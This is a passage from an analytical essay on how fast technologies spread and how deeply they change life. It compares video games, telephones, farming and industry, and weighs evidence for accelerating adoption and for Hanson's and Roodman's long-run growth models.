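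For the third interval, WARC reports that Newzoo counted 2.55 billion players in 2019, just under a third of humanity, and ITWeb (2020) gives 2.7 billion for 2020, or 35%. Hypebeast's *Three Billion People Now Play Video Games* reports that a rival firm, DFC Intelligence, counted 3.1 billion in mid-2020. If DFC's counts for earlier years would have been higher than Newzoo's by the same proportion, video games reached a third of humanity around 2017.

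The measured spread depends heavily on whether the technology is defined as the console or the video game. Consoles have been on sale for 54 years, but only about 8% of people play on them. Phone games reached a third of humanity roughly 25 years after *Snake*.

### Why the curve looks like a staircase

*Wherever Hardware, There'll be Games* (Jörnmark, Axelsson and Ernkvist, 2005) argues that video games kept growing because each new kind of hardware attracted customers whom the previous kinds had not reached. Arcades needed people nearby with coins to spend, consoles needed a household willing to buy a machine just for games, and phone games needed only a phone. Each platform could attract only a limited number of players, so total use rose in steps as new platforms appeared.

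A single S-curve can badly underestimate the eventual level of use in such a case. Suppose console use follows a logistic curve with a ceiling of 10% of the population, r = 0.2 and a midpoint of 1995. Phone games follow another, with a ceiling of 35%, r = 0.5 and a midpoint of 2015, and nobody plays on both. In 2003 total use is 8.4% and growing by about 0.3 percentage points a year, down from a peak of 0.5. An analyst who fitted one curve to the data up to 2003 would put the ceiling at around 10%, but by 2025 total use is about 45%.

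Something similar happened with the real data. Using sales from 1978 to 1984, Kohli and colleagues recorded that video game sales peaked in 1982, seven years after launch, but that was only the peak of the first wave. An analyst who extrapolated the growth of 1978–82 for one more year would have predicted sales of about $7.5 billion in 1983, but sales fell that year.

Older technologies can also recover for a while. Pinball's share of the arcade business fell from 80% in 1975 to 5% in 1984, mostly because of video games, but had risen to 34% by 1992. Manufacturers had used the new electronics to build better pinball machines. But these machines were expensive to make and maintain, and by about 2000 only one manufacturer was left.

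Sales figures also show smaller waves that ownership figures don't, because many buyers of each new console already have an old one. In the year to October 2001, a new generation of consoles was on sale, but the number of American homes with a console rose only from about 34 million to 36 million.

### Thirty-one electrical devices

Video games grew in steps, which makes their 10–90 time hard to define. Van den Bulte (2000), in *New Product Diffusion Acceleration*, measured the spread of 31 electrical household products in the United States, using data from 1923 to 1996. He fitted logistic curves to all of them together, estimating each product's ceiling and speed, r.

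The average speed was about 0.48, and it rose by about 0.09 per decade. The estimated time for a product to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling fell from 13.8 years for one that reached 5% of households in 1946 to 6.9 years for one that reached 5% in 1980. This 10–90 time equals 4.4/r, where r is the speed, so the two products had speeds of 0.32 and 0.64. The speed therefore doubled in 34 years, growing by about 2% a year.

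Van den Bulte could explain almost all the differences in speed with three things:

- **Income and the business cycle.** Purchasing power rose over the period, and unemployment varied.
- **Demographic change.**
- **The kind of product.** Whether a product was expensive made a sizeable difference. Personal computers and video recorders, which came in competing formats early on, spread faster than other products once they had reached 5% of households.

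After he accounted for these, no trend over time remained, so there was no need to assume that people had become keener on new things. A recent launch date alone is therefore a poor reason for a forecaster to expect fast adoption. But with only 31 products, it is hard to separate the effects of causes that changed together. Incomes rose over the same decades, and products with competing formats appear only late in the data.

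The estimated ceilings are another weakness. Sood and Van den Bulte later warned that estimates from short data series are biased and may have exaggerated the acceleration in some studies. They instead measured how long devices took to reach fixed shares of all households, and still found that adoption had become faster.

Radio, television and mobile phones spread faster than other products after reaching 5% of households, even though they needed expensive networks of transmitters. This is probably because much of the delay came earlier. In Kohli and colleagues' list of 32 products, the gap between invention and substantial sales averaged 8.3 years, but it was 12 years for radio and black-and-white television, 13 for mobile phones and 17 for video recorders. The 10–90 time leaves out this gap, which did not shrink over the twentieth century.

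### Using devices people already own

The installed base is the equipment already in use that a new product can run on. When the Odyssey went on sale, almost every American home had a television to connect it to. Later games ran on computers that people had bought for work or study, and then on phones. GamesBeat reported that more than two-fifths of humanity owned a smartphone by 2020. These people could play phone games without buying new hardware, and many of the games were free.

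The landline telephone had no such base. After Alexander Graham Bell patented it in 1876, telephone companies had to run a wire to every home, and the last homes were the most difficult and expensive to connect. A telephone was also of little use until other people had one. According to the Census Bureau's historical statistics, about 35% of American households had a telephone in 1920, 41% in 1930, 37% in 1940 and 62% in 1950. The share fell in the 1930s because many families could no longer afford the monthly bill. It passed 50% around 1946, about 70 years after the patent. Desjardins, in *A brief history of technology*, notes that it reached 80% only in the 1960s.

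Game consoles took about half as long to get from first sale to the same point. Americans were much richer in the 1970s than in the 1870s, which explains some of the difference. A console is also useful even to the only owner in town. Still, 37 years is slow for a product that could use a television people already had. Most households without children saw little reason to buy one, while more than 80% of homes with 13- to 17-year-olds had a console in 2001. Already owning the equipment a product needs removes one cause of delay, but people still have to want the product and be able to afford it.

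Phone games are stronger evidence for the effect, because players didn't have to buy a machine either. Desjardins makes a similar point about tablets. The share of Americans using them rose from almost zero to about half in around five years, and tablets could use internet connections people already had. WIPO gives the same reason for the fast spread of chatbots.

The installed base of devices also limits how far a technology can spread. Once most people with a suitable device use the technology, it can grow only about as fast as ownership of the device. Newzoo forecasts that 62% of people online will play games in 2026, up from 61.5% the year before, while the number of people online will grow by 3.5% to 5.97 billion. Together these imply a 4.4% rise in players, about four-fifths of it from people getting online.

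## Checking whether technologies spread faster than they used to

Farming took more than 3,000 years to cross Europe, while phone games reached a third of humanity in about 25 years. Contrasts like this have convinced many people that each new technology spreads faster than the last. DeSilver (2014), in *Chart of the Week*, wrote of an "ever-accelerating rate of technology adoption" in the United States. Reaction Wheel's *The Illusion of Acceleration* (2024) accepts most of the data behind a popular chart of technology adoption, but considers it only partly true that adoption is speeding up.

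The table below combines the earlier cases with a few new ones. The figures for canals and monasteries come from Grubler's *Time for a Change* (1997). The figures for how long technologies took to spread from 10% to half of American homes come from a blog post, The Pietist Schoolman's *The Spread of Technology since 1900* (2012). In the modern rows, "imitation" means that people bought or copied a technology without its first users moving to their area.

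| What spread | Start event | End event | Area | Years | Migration or imitation | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First *Homo sapiens* | Departure from Africa | Arrival in Australia | Southern Asia to Australia | Perhaps 10,000 | Migration | Weak |
| Farming | Start of spread from the Near East | Arrival in the north-west | Europe | Over 3,000 | Mostly migration | Good |
| Hunter-gatherer pottery | Arrival north of the Caspian | Arrival at the Baltic | Eastern Europe | 300–400 | Mostly imitation | Fair |
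| Wheeled vehicles | Invention near the Black Sea (assumed) | Arrival in northern Germany | Part of Europe | 80–515 | Probably imitation | Weak |
| Potter's wheel | First wheel-coiled pots | Lasting use | Southern Levant | Over 2,000 | Both | Fair |
| Cistercian monasteries | First abbey, 1098 | 80% of all foundations | Europe | About 100 | Mostly migration | Good |
| Canals | 10% of peak length | 90% of peak length | United States | 31 | Imitation | Good |
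| Telegraph | Invention, 1835 | First use, on average | 29 countries | 51 | Imitation | Fair (modelled) |
| Telephone | Patent, 1876 | Half of homes | United States | 70 | Imitation | Good |
| Telephone | 10% of homes | Half of homes | United States | 32 | Imitation | Fair |
| Electric motors | First use, 1883 | Half of factory power | United States | 36 | Imitation | Good |
| Radio | 10% of homes | Half of homes | United States | 5 | Imitation | Fair |
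| Hybrid corn | 10% of ceiling | 90% of ceiling | Iowa | 4.3 | Imitation | Good |
| Video games | First sale, 1972 | Half of homes | United States | 37 | Imitation | Fair |
| Mobile phones | Prototype, 1973 | First use, on average | 71 countries | 14 | Imitation | Fair (modelled) |
| Mobile phones | 10% of homes | Half of homes | United States | 6 | Imitation | Fair |

A fair comparison needs matching start and end events and areas of similar size, and few pairs of rows in the table meet these conditions. The telegraph and the mobile phone roughly meet them, because both figures are average adoption lags. The telephone, radio and mobile phone can also be compared by the time each took to spread from 10% to half of American homes. Canals and hybrid corn both have 10–90 times, but the canal figure is for a national network and the corn figure is for a single state. The rows for farming, pottery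 and wagons cover only arrival, so their closest modern equivalents are adoption lags. The potter's wheel has no modern equivalent in the table, because its 2,000 years include periods when nobody in the region had the skill.

### Errors that make new technologies look faster

Popular lists often count from invention for old technologies and from launch for new ones. Total Retail, citing US Census figures, reports that the telephone took 70 years to reach half of American homes and the internet took eight. The 70 years is consistent with counting from Bell's patent, but the eight years are counted from when the internet became readily available to the public. McGraw Hill's *We've Gotta Have It* (2013) dates ARPANET, the internet's military forerunner, to 1969. Half of American homes were online by 2001, so the internet took 32 years if it is also counted from its first working version. By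 that measure, it spread about twice as fast as the telephone, rather than almost nine times as fast.

Kohli and colleagues found that household products with a longer gap between development and launch also took longer to reach peak sales.

Another error is to ignore new technologies that are still spreading slowly. Suppose that in every era, half of all technologies take 10 years to become common and the other half take 50. By 2026, all those from 1926 have become common, in an average of 30 years. Only the fast half of those from 2006 have done so, in an average of 10 years. Technologies therefore seem to spread three times as fast as they used to, although nothing has changed. The dishwasher, for example, took 33 years to go from 10% of American homes in 1963 to half in 1996, a year longer than the telephone took. A list of finished cases drawn up in 1990 would have left it out.

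Lists of successful technologies also leave out failures. Grubler mentions more than 1,000 nineteenth-century American patents for devices to stop sparks from wood-burning locomotives, none of which solved the problem. Leaving out failures makes every era look faster, and it can also create a false acceleration if people launch more products over time. Suppose that in every era, one product in 1,000 spreads to most of its market within two years. An era with 100 launches has about a 10% chance of at least one such success (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰), while an era with 10,000 launches has almost a 100% chance. As launches increased, the shortest time on record would keep falling even if the typical product spread no faster.

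Sutherland (2019), in *Technological progress is as messy as Darwinian evolution*, repeats a famous but flawed comparison, in which the telephone took 75 years to reach 50 million users and the phone game *Pokémon Go* took 19 days. Telephone companies had to run wires to people's homes, while the game ran on phones that people already carried. Fifty million people were also about two-thirds of the American population in 1900, but less than 1% of the world's population in 2016. The threshold matters even for a single technology. According to Caslon Analytics' *Communication Statistics*, radio took 38 years to reach 50 million Americans but only 15 years to reach 70% of American homes.

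The figure for *Pokémon Go* also counts people who only tried it. If 60% of phone owners try an app in its first month and a tenth of them still use it a year later, the share who have tried it passes 50% within weeks, even though only 6% of phone owners become regular users.

Comparisons with the distant past can also mislead because averages over long periods include pauses and reversals. In *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, Perreault (2012) collected 573 measurements of how fast the dimensions of objects such as arrowheads, clay pipes and longhouses had changed. A typical dimension changed by about 2% over one year and 42% over 1,000 years, so the average rate over the longer period was 63 times slower. Perreault measured changes in size, not the spread of technologies, but the speeds at which pottery spread across regions and continents show a similar pattern.

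### The case for acceleration

These errors cannot explain the whole difference between prehistoric and modern spread. Even at 10 km a year, the highest estimate for pottery in eastern Europe, a technology would take 1,000 years to cover 10,000 km. The telegraph took about 51 years on average to reach countries on several continents.

Adoption lags have also fallen within the past two centuries. In WIPO's estimates, the lag shrinks by 1.1% for each year later a technology was invented, so it halves about every 62 years. The decline is 0.7% a year in advanced economies and 1.2% in developing ones. Part of the decline could arise because recent technologies have not had time to show long lags. 4G, for example, dates from 2009, so data up to 2023 cannot show a lag longer than 14 years. But 99% of the usable estimates for 4G are four years or less, so this cutoff is probably not the main cause.

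WIPO finds a much steeper decline, 5.7% a year, for technologies invented after 1990. The only technologies in that group are three generations of mobile network, so the figure is a poor guide to technology in general. Older data also show a speed-up. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* finds that countries' levels of use converged three times as fast for technologies developed since 1925 as for earlier ones.

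Faster communication and trade are plausible reasons for technologies spreading faster. A manufacturer can now announce a product to the whole world in a day and ship it from one factory to a hundred countries, where people can use it before anyone there knows how to make it.

Spread within a country has also accelerated. *New Product Diffusion Acceleration* finds that the 10–90 time for American household devices halved between 1946 and 1980. The acceleration was real, even though rising incomes and other known causes explain almost all of it. People who are richer than their grandparents can buy new devices sooner, for as long as they stay richer.

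### The case against acceleration

Grubler's best-known example of an old S-curve is the spread of the Cistercians, a Catholic monastic order. Robert of Molesme founded their first abbey at Cîteaux, in Burgundy, in 1098. Cistercian monks then founded daughter houses further away, and some existing monasteries joined the order. The Cistercians eventually had about 740 houses. About 80% of them dated from the order's first century, and nearly half from the 30 years between 1125 and 1155. Grubler judges that the order's initial spread through Europe was about as fast as the spread of canals through the United States some 700 years later.

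The order and canals spread at similar speeds only if the ceiling is the smaller number of houses in the order's first wave. If the ceiling is the full 740 houses, the order probably reached 10% by around 1130 and reached 90% only after 1198. Its 10–90 time would then be nearly 70 years or more, compared with 31 for canals.

Grubler claims more broadly that the S-shape stays the same across centuries and cultures, though the speed can vary. In a sample of 265 technological, economic and social changes in the United States, the time taken to go from 10% to 90% of the final level ranged from a few years to more than two centuries, with a mean of 41 years.

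Some comparisons between similar technologies, however, show little or no acceleration. Cars replaced horses on American roads with a 10–90 time of 12 years in the early twentieth century, and catalytic converters spread through the American car fleet in the same time more than half a century later. Grubler attributes this to horses and cars both having working lives of about 10 to 12 years, so that owners replaced them at about the same rate. Radio took five years to go from 10% to half of American homes, mostly in the 1920s, while the mobile phone took six and the internet seven in the 1990s. The Geography of Transport Systems' *US Household Penetration of Telecommunications, 1920-2025* attributes radio's speed to its simple technology and lack of wires.

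Whether construction of transport networks in the United States sped up or slowed down depends on whether it is measured in miles or as a share of the final network. As a share, construction slowed down, with a 10–90 time of 31 years for canals, 55 for railways and 64 for surfaced roads. In miles per year, builders added roads at least 48 times as fast as canals, because the road network was at least 100 times as long as the canal network at its peak.

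Better communication may also matter less than it seems, because news often travelled quickly before the telegraph. In 1830 English farm workers attacked threshing machines, and the protests spread with a 10–90 time of 13 days. Ten years later Britain introduced the postage stamp, and 37 other countries in Europe and the Americas took close to 50 years to copy it. Their governments almost certainly knew about stamps long before then, so something other than slow news must have held them back.

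Many modern energy technologies have spread slowly. WIPO's average adoption lag for solar power is 56 years, longer than the telegraph's. Much of that lag comes from counting from a silicon cell made in 1954, when solar electricity was far too expensive for ordinary use. The same start-date error can therefore hide an acceleration as well as create the appearance of one. Large systems provide stronger evidence of slow spread. Grubler and colleagues give a 10–90 time of 80 years for the combined length of all transport networks, in both the United States and the Soviet Union, but replacing steam locomotives on existing railways took only 12 or 13 years. *The history and politics of energy transitions* concludes that people who expect long energy transitions and people who expect short ones are each partly right.

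Grubler also calculated an average rate of change for the United States since 1800. It rose over the long run, with large swings, and fell after 1970. One explanation he offers for the rise is that many more technologies are spreading at once, although no single technology spreads faster than before, other things being equal. But incomes have risen and transport has become cheaper, so his argument is better evidence against a built-in tendency to accelerate than against acceleration itself.

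### A comparison of 112 technologies

The broadest test so far is *Drivers of technology diffusion speed in countries*, by Greene, Gidden and colleagues (2026). They started with 5,990 national time series for 130 technologies, from canals and washing machines to vaccines and social media. They fitted a logistic curve to each series and used its steepness, r, as the speed. To remove poor fits, they kept a series only if the curve explained at least 95% of its variation and r was between 0 and 1. This left 1,750 series for 112 technologies, although their description of the method gives 1,555. The median speed was 0.16, which means it took 27.5 years to go from 10% to 90% of the curve's ceiling.

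The 10–90 time fell from 44 years for the oldest technology, first sold in 1743, to 7.2 years for the newest, first sold in 2011. Few of the technologies were first sold near either of those dates. Half of the dated series are for technologies first sold by 1887, and three-quarters for technologies first sold by 1936.

The regression gives a better estimate of the trend. In it, speed rises by about 0.002 for each year later a technology was first sold. The regression line passes through the averages of the data, roughly the year 1900 and a speed of 0.23. The 10–90 time is therefore 4.4/0.23, or 19 years, for a technology first sold in 1900, and 4.4/0.43, or about 10 years, for one first sold in 2000. When Greene and colleagues used a single median speed for each technology, so that those with data from many countries did not dominate, the slope fell to about 0.001. With that slope and the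 same starting point, the time for a technology first sold in 2000 would be about 13 years.

The filters could bias this trend in either direction. A speed limit of 1 excludes any case with a 10–90 time below 4.4 years, and such cases may be more common now. Slow recent technologies may not yet have enough of an S-curve to fit. The data also include only technologies successful enough for someone to record their use, and the older ones may be more complex. The upward trend remained when Greene and colleagues allowed separately for each technology's cost and size, its materials and its working life, so the difference between old infrastructure and new gadgets does not fully explain it.

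The kind of technology still makes a large difference. The median speed was 0.08 for infrastructure and 0.26 for digital technologies, which means they took about 55 and 17 years, respectively, to grow from 10% to 90% of their ceiling. Energy supply also had a median of 0.26. This doesn't necessarily contradict the evidence for slow energy transitions, because speeds are measured relative to each country's own ceiling, and the ceiling for wind power may be only a small share of a country's electricity.

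Country characteristics explained much less. State capacity, a government's ability to carry out its policies, accounted for only 2% of the variation in speed. Spending on research and public attitudes to technology had no significant effect. The year of first sale alone accounted for 27%, while cost and size, materials and working life each accounted for 6–7%. No combination of country and technology characteristics explained more than 32%.

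In WIPO's analysis of adoption lags, technology also mattered more than country, accounting for 58% of the variation on its own, compared with 28% for country. Countries may matter more for when a technology arrives than for how fast it then spreads. The two studies do not show this directly, because WIPO's figure includes every lasting difference between countries, while Greene and colleagues tested a few measurable ones.

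### Which speeds have risen

Technologies clearly reach new countries faster than they used to, taking years or decades to cover distances that once took centuries or millennia. For inventions of the past two centuries, a reasonable estimate is that the average lag fell by about two-thirds per century. The lag almost certainly fell, but the size of the fall is less certain because the estimate depends on start dates and modelled adoption dates.

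Technologies also spread faster within countries than they used to, but this change is smaller. The 10–90 time for a typical technology probably fell by a third to a half over the twentieth century, and it fell more for American household devices. This estimate deserves moderate confidence, because the differences between technologies are larger than the trend, and some products of the 1920s and 1930s spread as fast as those of the 1990s.

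There is no good evidence that the time from invention to a usable product has shortened similarly, or that large systems are being built faster. Few large systems begun in recent decades are complete, so it is too early to say whether they are spreading faster than railways did. The recent invention of a technology is therefore a good reason to expect it to reach many countries quickly, but a much weaker reason to expect rapid change in anything that needs new infrastructure.

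## Judging how deeply a transition changes life

Phone games spread far faster than farming did, but farming obviously changed life more. It is harder to say how much more, because different measures of depth rank different transitions highest.

| Measure of depth | What ranks highest | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of the world economy | Farming and industry | Output figures before about 1500 are mostly guesswork |
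| Population and energy use | Farming for population, industry for the pace of the rise in energy use | More people need not mean better lives |
| Health and income | Industry | Farming may have made health worse |
| Breadth of use across the economy | Electricity and computers | A technology can be everywhere and disrupt little |

About 4 million people were alive when farming began, about 1 billion in 1800 and more than 8 billion today. Population grew about 250-fold in the farming era and has grown eightfold since. Energy use per person rose by similar multiples in the two periods. The historian Ian Morris estimates that people in the most developed part of the West each used about 5,000 kilocalories a day in 10,000 BC, 38,000 in 1800 and 230,000 in 2000, counting fuel and materials as well as food. That is nearly an eightfold rise over almost 12,000 years, followed by a sixfold rise in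 200 years.

Health and income are even stronger evidence of how deeply industry changed life. Muehlhauser's *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?* estimates that average life expectancy probably stayed between 25 and 30 years until the industrial era and has since peaked about 36 years higher. World income per person, in 1990 dollars, was between $90 and $200 until 1800, then rose to $300 in 1850, $679 in 1900 and $6,539 in 2000. Even the worst disasters had little lasting effect by comparison. In *Three wild speculations*, Muehlhauser estimates that the Black Death and Genghis Khan's conquests each killed about 10% of the world's people, but well-being later returned to roughly its old level.

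These figures include a great deal of change that came after the Industrial Revolution. Income per person rose almost tenfold in the twentieth century, when electricity, vaccines and artificial fertiliser also spread. Muehlhauser assumes that industrialisation was the main cause of the change, but says the assumption could well be wrong.

His charts start in 1000 BC, too late to compare industry with the arrival of farming. Skeletons suggest that many early farmers were shorter and less healthy than the foragers before them. Farming might therefore count as a step backwards by health, although it ranks first by population. Income and health can also diverge within one transition. According to LSE (2022), rising material living standards in early industrial England did not always bring better health or shorter working hours.

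### General-purpose technologies

Some economists judge how deeply a technology changes life by how widely it is used, so they look for general-purpose technologies. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey require that such a technology start out crude, keep improving, spread across most of the economy and make many further inventions possible. It must also have no close substitutes, which rules out the felt-tip pen. In a 2005 book, they listed 24 technologies that qualify.

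| Period | General-purpose technologies |
|---|---|
| Before the Common Era | Domesticated plants, domesticated animals, smelting, the wheel, writing, bronze, iron |
| Middle Ages to 1750 | Water wheel, three-masted sailing ship, printing |
| 1750 to 1900 | Steam engine, factory system, railways, iron steamship, internal combustion engine, electricity |
| Since 1900 | Cars, aeroplanes, mass production, computers, lean production, the internet, biotechnology, nanotechnology |

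The list does not rank its entries, so lean production, a way of running factories with little stock and waste, counts the same as the domestication of plants. The list's boundaries are also debatable. In a review of the book, *Economic Transformations*, Mokyr (2006) asks why ships qualify when the screw, which is part of almost every machine, does not.

Bekar and colleagues deliberately leave economic upheaval out of their definition of a general-purpose technology, because a technology can be widely used without causing it. Astronomers, surgeons and supermarket cashiers all use lasers, for example, but lasers fitted into the existing economy and required little reorganisation. Breadth of use therefore can't replace the other measures of how deeply a technology changes life.

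A narrow technology can also have an important and lasting effect. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of nuclear weapons, which have few economic uses but permanently changed how great powers deal with each other. They treat practically irreversible change as the core of any transformation. They rank electricity below the agricultural and industrial revolutions because it did not by itself change the nature of civilisation as much.

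### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, by the economist Robin Hanson (1998), measured depth by the growth rate of the world economy. Hanson divided the past two million years into growth modes, long periods in which world output doubled at a roughly steady rate. For most of that time, his output figures are population estimates. Nearly everyone lived close to subsistence, so better ways of producing food led to more people rather than richer ones.

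| Growth mode | Doubling time | Doublings of output | Speed-up over the previous mode | Length of the transition into it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 8.9 | – | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 7.6 | About 250 times | A few millennia |
| Industry | 6.3 years in the model, about 15 observed | Over 9.2 | 144 times in the model, about 60 observed | A few centuries |

The transitions to farming and industry were both short compared with the doubling times that preceded them. If the transition to farming took 2,000 to 4,000 years, it lasted 1–2% of the foraging doubling time. If the transition to industry took 200 to 300 years, it lasted 22–33% of the farming doubling time. Hanson's *Flexible Law Wins* puts both at under a quarter, which is true of industry only if its transition took less than about 230 years.

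Hanson's model also describes how sharp each transition was. It combines the output of the old mode, x, with that of the new mode, y:

total output = (xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a)

If *a* is above 1, the two modes mostly substitute for each other and the change is sudden. If *a* is below 1, each makes the other more valuable and the change is gradual. The best fit was 2.4 for farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. It was 0.094 for industry, which made better farm tools and employed workers freed by better farming.

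The model's doubling time of 6.3 years for industry is a projection. Hanson explained the slower growth of the 1990s as a stage in a long transition, in which the new mode would overtake the old one in 2020. His data ended in 2000, so later growth can be used to test the model. The model's growth rate is an average of the two modes' rates, weighted by xᵃ and yᵃ. This implies growth of about 5.3% a year from 2000 to 2019, which would have multiplied world output by 2.7, but output only doubled. The observed doubling time of 15 years is therefore a safer figure for industry than 6.3.

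The difference affects Hanson's best-known forecast, that another transition of this kind would make the economy double in somewhere between a week and a month. Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives doubling times of three weeks to three months. Both ranges are based on only two earlier jumps, so they illustrate a pattern but can't show how likely it is to continue.

### Why fire, writing and computers are not modes

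In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson argues that farming and industry were the rare innovations that changed the growth rate, while fire, writing, computers and plastics were improvements within a growth mode.

His explanation is that improving one part of an economy usually helps the whole only a little. Suppose an industry makes up 10% of the economy and an invention lets it run at no cost. People can move its workers and equipment elsewhere, which raises total output by about 11%. That gain is large, but it happens once, and the economy would grow as much in a little over two years at today's pace.

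Farming escaped this limit because food was most of what people produced, and more food supported more farmers. What made industry different is less clear. Hanson tentatively suggests that knowledge began to spread through networks of specialists, and notes that the number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750. *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021) similarly describes the essence of the Industrial Revolution as the invention of a new method of invention.

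The evidence that computers did not change the growth rate is fairly good, because world output grew at a roughly steady rate from 1950 to 2003. There is almost no evidence on whether fire did. Hanson has only three population estimates for the whole foraging era: 10,000 people two million years ago, half a million around 750,000 BC and about 4 million in 10,000 BC. These give doubling times of about 220,000 years before the middle date and 250,000 after it. But the middle date could be anywhere between 1 million and 500,000 BC. If it was 1 million BC, growth later fell by almost half, and if it was 500,000 BC, growth later rose by about 60%. Fire could therefore have had a large effect on growth that these estimates don't show.

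A technology can also be essential to a later acceleration in growth without causing one itself. Engineers probably could not have developed steam power without writing, but a measure based on growth rates does not count that contribution.

### Are the modes real?

Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, found that most data on growth before modern times are extremely unreliable. One widely used series, covering 10,000 to 400 BC, seems to come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

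Small errors in population estimates can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. Common estimates put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in AD 1 and 425 million in 1500. By these figures, population doubled about every 1,850 years before AD 1 and every 1,130 years after it, which looks like acceleration. If the true figure for AD 1 was 1.5 times as high, the doubling times would be about 1,670 and 2,040 years, which would mean growth slowed down.

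Such errors matter much less for the estimated jump from foraging to farming. Even if the estimate for 10,000 BC were wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the foraging doubling time would still be at least 167,000 years. The weak data are more of a reason to doubt that growth was steady within each mode than to doubt the large differences between modes.

Another objection is that growth may have accelerated smoothly, with no separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a model whose core is

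growth rate = s × yᴮ

where y is world output and s is a constant. If B is zero, the growth rate never changes. If B is above zero, a larger economy grows faster. The usual explanation is that more people have more ideas, which anyone can use, and that these ideas raise output and support still more people. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output makes the growth rate about 1.46 times as high. Each doubling then takes about two-thirds as long as the one before. An endless series of such doublings adds up to only about three times the length of the first, so output in the model becomes infinite at a definite date, with a median estimate of 2047.

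Roodman does not expect infinite output, and takes the result as a sign that the model leaves something out. The model also fits recent history badly. Without random shocks, reaching infinity in 2047 would have required growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019, but growth over the previous two decades averaged 3.7%. Output was also higher in the first century of industrialisation than the model predicts from earlier data, and has been lower than it predicts since 1960.

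This pattern favours separate episodes, and in a comment on Garfinkel's essay, Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in bursts. But steady modes don't fit well either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out there that the growth rate kept rising after 1500, when the data are best, and a model with three steady rates can't reproduce that. Such a model also has more parameters to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. The data can't settle what happened before 1500. Growth clearly sped up between 1500 and the twentieth century but has not sped up since 1960.

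Economic historians also find that industrial growth began slowly. In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021) estimated English productivity from wages and population. Wages should fall when more workers share the same land, so if wages don't fall as population grows, that implies productivity is rising. They found no productivity growth before 1600, about 2% per decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% per decade from 1810 to 1860.

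Incomes also grew slowly at first. Nicholas Crafts's estimates, reported by Econlib, imply that British income per person grew by about 0.2% a year from 1760 to 1800, 0.5% from 1800 to 1830, and 1.6% from 1830 to 1860. Many workers elsewhere waited longer for higher incomes. Only one of the cities discussed in *The Hinge of Human History* (DeLong, 2023) had substantially higher real wages in 1870 than in 1730.

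Hanson's account allows for a slow start, because his model makes the industrial transition gradual and counts total output, including output from a growing population. The assumption of a constant percentage growth rate is easier to challenge. Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity tends to rise by a fixed amount each year, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. The yearly amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. On this evidence, the changes of the early twentieth century rank with those of the Industrial Revolution, although Hanson places both in the same growth mode.

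### Why computers show up so little in growth figures

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American output per hour grew by almost 3% a year from the late 1940s to 1973, but by only about 1.5% a year from 1973 to 1995, while companies were buying computers in large numbers.

Part of the answer was delay, as with the electrification of factories. Productivity growth rose to about 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, first through better and cheaper computer equipment and then through its use in industries such as retail. It then fell back to about 1.5%. An extra 1.5 percentage points a year for nine years leaves output per hour about 14% higher than it would otherwise have been. This is a valuable gain in the level of output, but not a lasting rise in growth. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) similarly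 describe the light bulb as raising productivity growth while people were adopting it, with the effect fading once the market was saturated.

Robert Gordon argued in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that computers mattered less than earlier inventions. Between 1870 and 1970, Americans gained running water, electric light, cars, refrigerators and modern medicine, which changed almost every part of daily life. Computers mainly changed communication, entertainment and information processing. Many of the earlier gains, such as no longer having to carry water from a well, could also happen only once.

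The most common reply is that output figures miss many of the benefits, because people pay nothing for search engines, maps or video calls. In surveys by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the typical American wanted about $17,500 to give up search engines for a year. These answers are hypothetical, and they measure how much people would miss a service, not how much output it creates. Earlier output figures also missed benefits, including most of the value of a child surviving an infection. Chad Syverson calculated in 2017 that if American productivity had not slowed after 2004, output in 2015 would have been about $3 trillion higher. Most estimates of the missing value of digital services were much smaller.

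The comparison with industry also puts computers at a disadvantage, because it compares one group of technologies with everything that happened after 1760. The steam engine is a fairer comparison. Commonly cited estimates put steam's contribution to productivity growth at 0.34 percentage points a year, and information technology's at 0.6 points a year between 1995 and 2005. Steam's effect lasted much longer but started slowly. Mokyr notes that the 2005 book treats steam as a relatively minor factor in the Industrial Revolution before 1830.

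Computers therefore look like a normal general-purpose technology, with an effect similar in size to that of steam. Gordon is probably right that they changed less than all the inventions from 1870 to 1970 combined. Computers could still have a larger effect later, but half a century of widespread business use has not produced a new growth mode.

### Do deep changes have to be slow?

Garfinkel (2023) concludes in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually transform economies, armies and politics very gradually. Farming and industry fit that pattern, but antibiotics and video games do not.

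| Case | How long it took | Effect on growth | Effect on health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming | Over 3,000 years to cross Europe | Very large | Possibly negative at first |
| Industry | A few centuries | Very large | Very large, mostly after 1850 |
| Video games | 37 years from first sale to half of American homes | None visible | None visible |
| Antibiotics | 17 years from discovery to general sale in America, then a few years to common use | None visible | Large |

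Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, but nobody could make enough of it to treat patients until the early 1940s. American companies then learned to mass-produce it for the war, and pharmacies began selling it in 1945. According to Armstrong, Conn and Pinner (1999), the American death rate from infectious disease fell by 2.8% a year from 1900 to 1937 and by 8.2% a year from 1938 to 1952. At the earlier pace, the rate would have fallen by about a third between 1938 and 1952, but it fell by about 70%. Other drugs and better living conditions account for some of the decline. Many poorer countries waited much longer for antibiotics.

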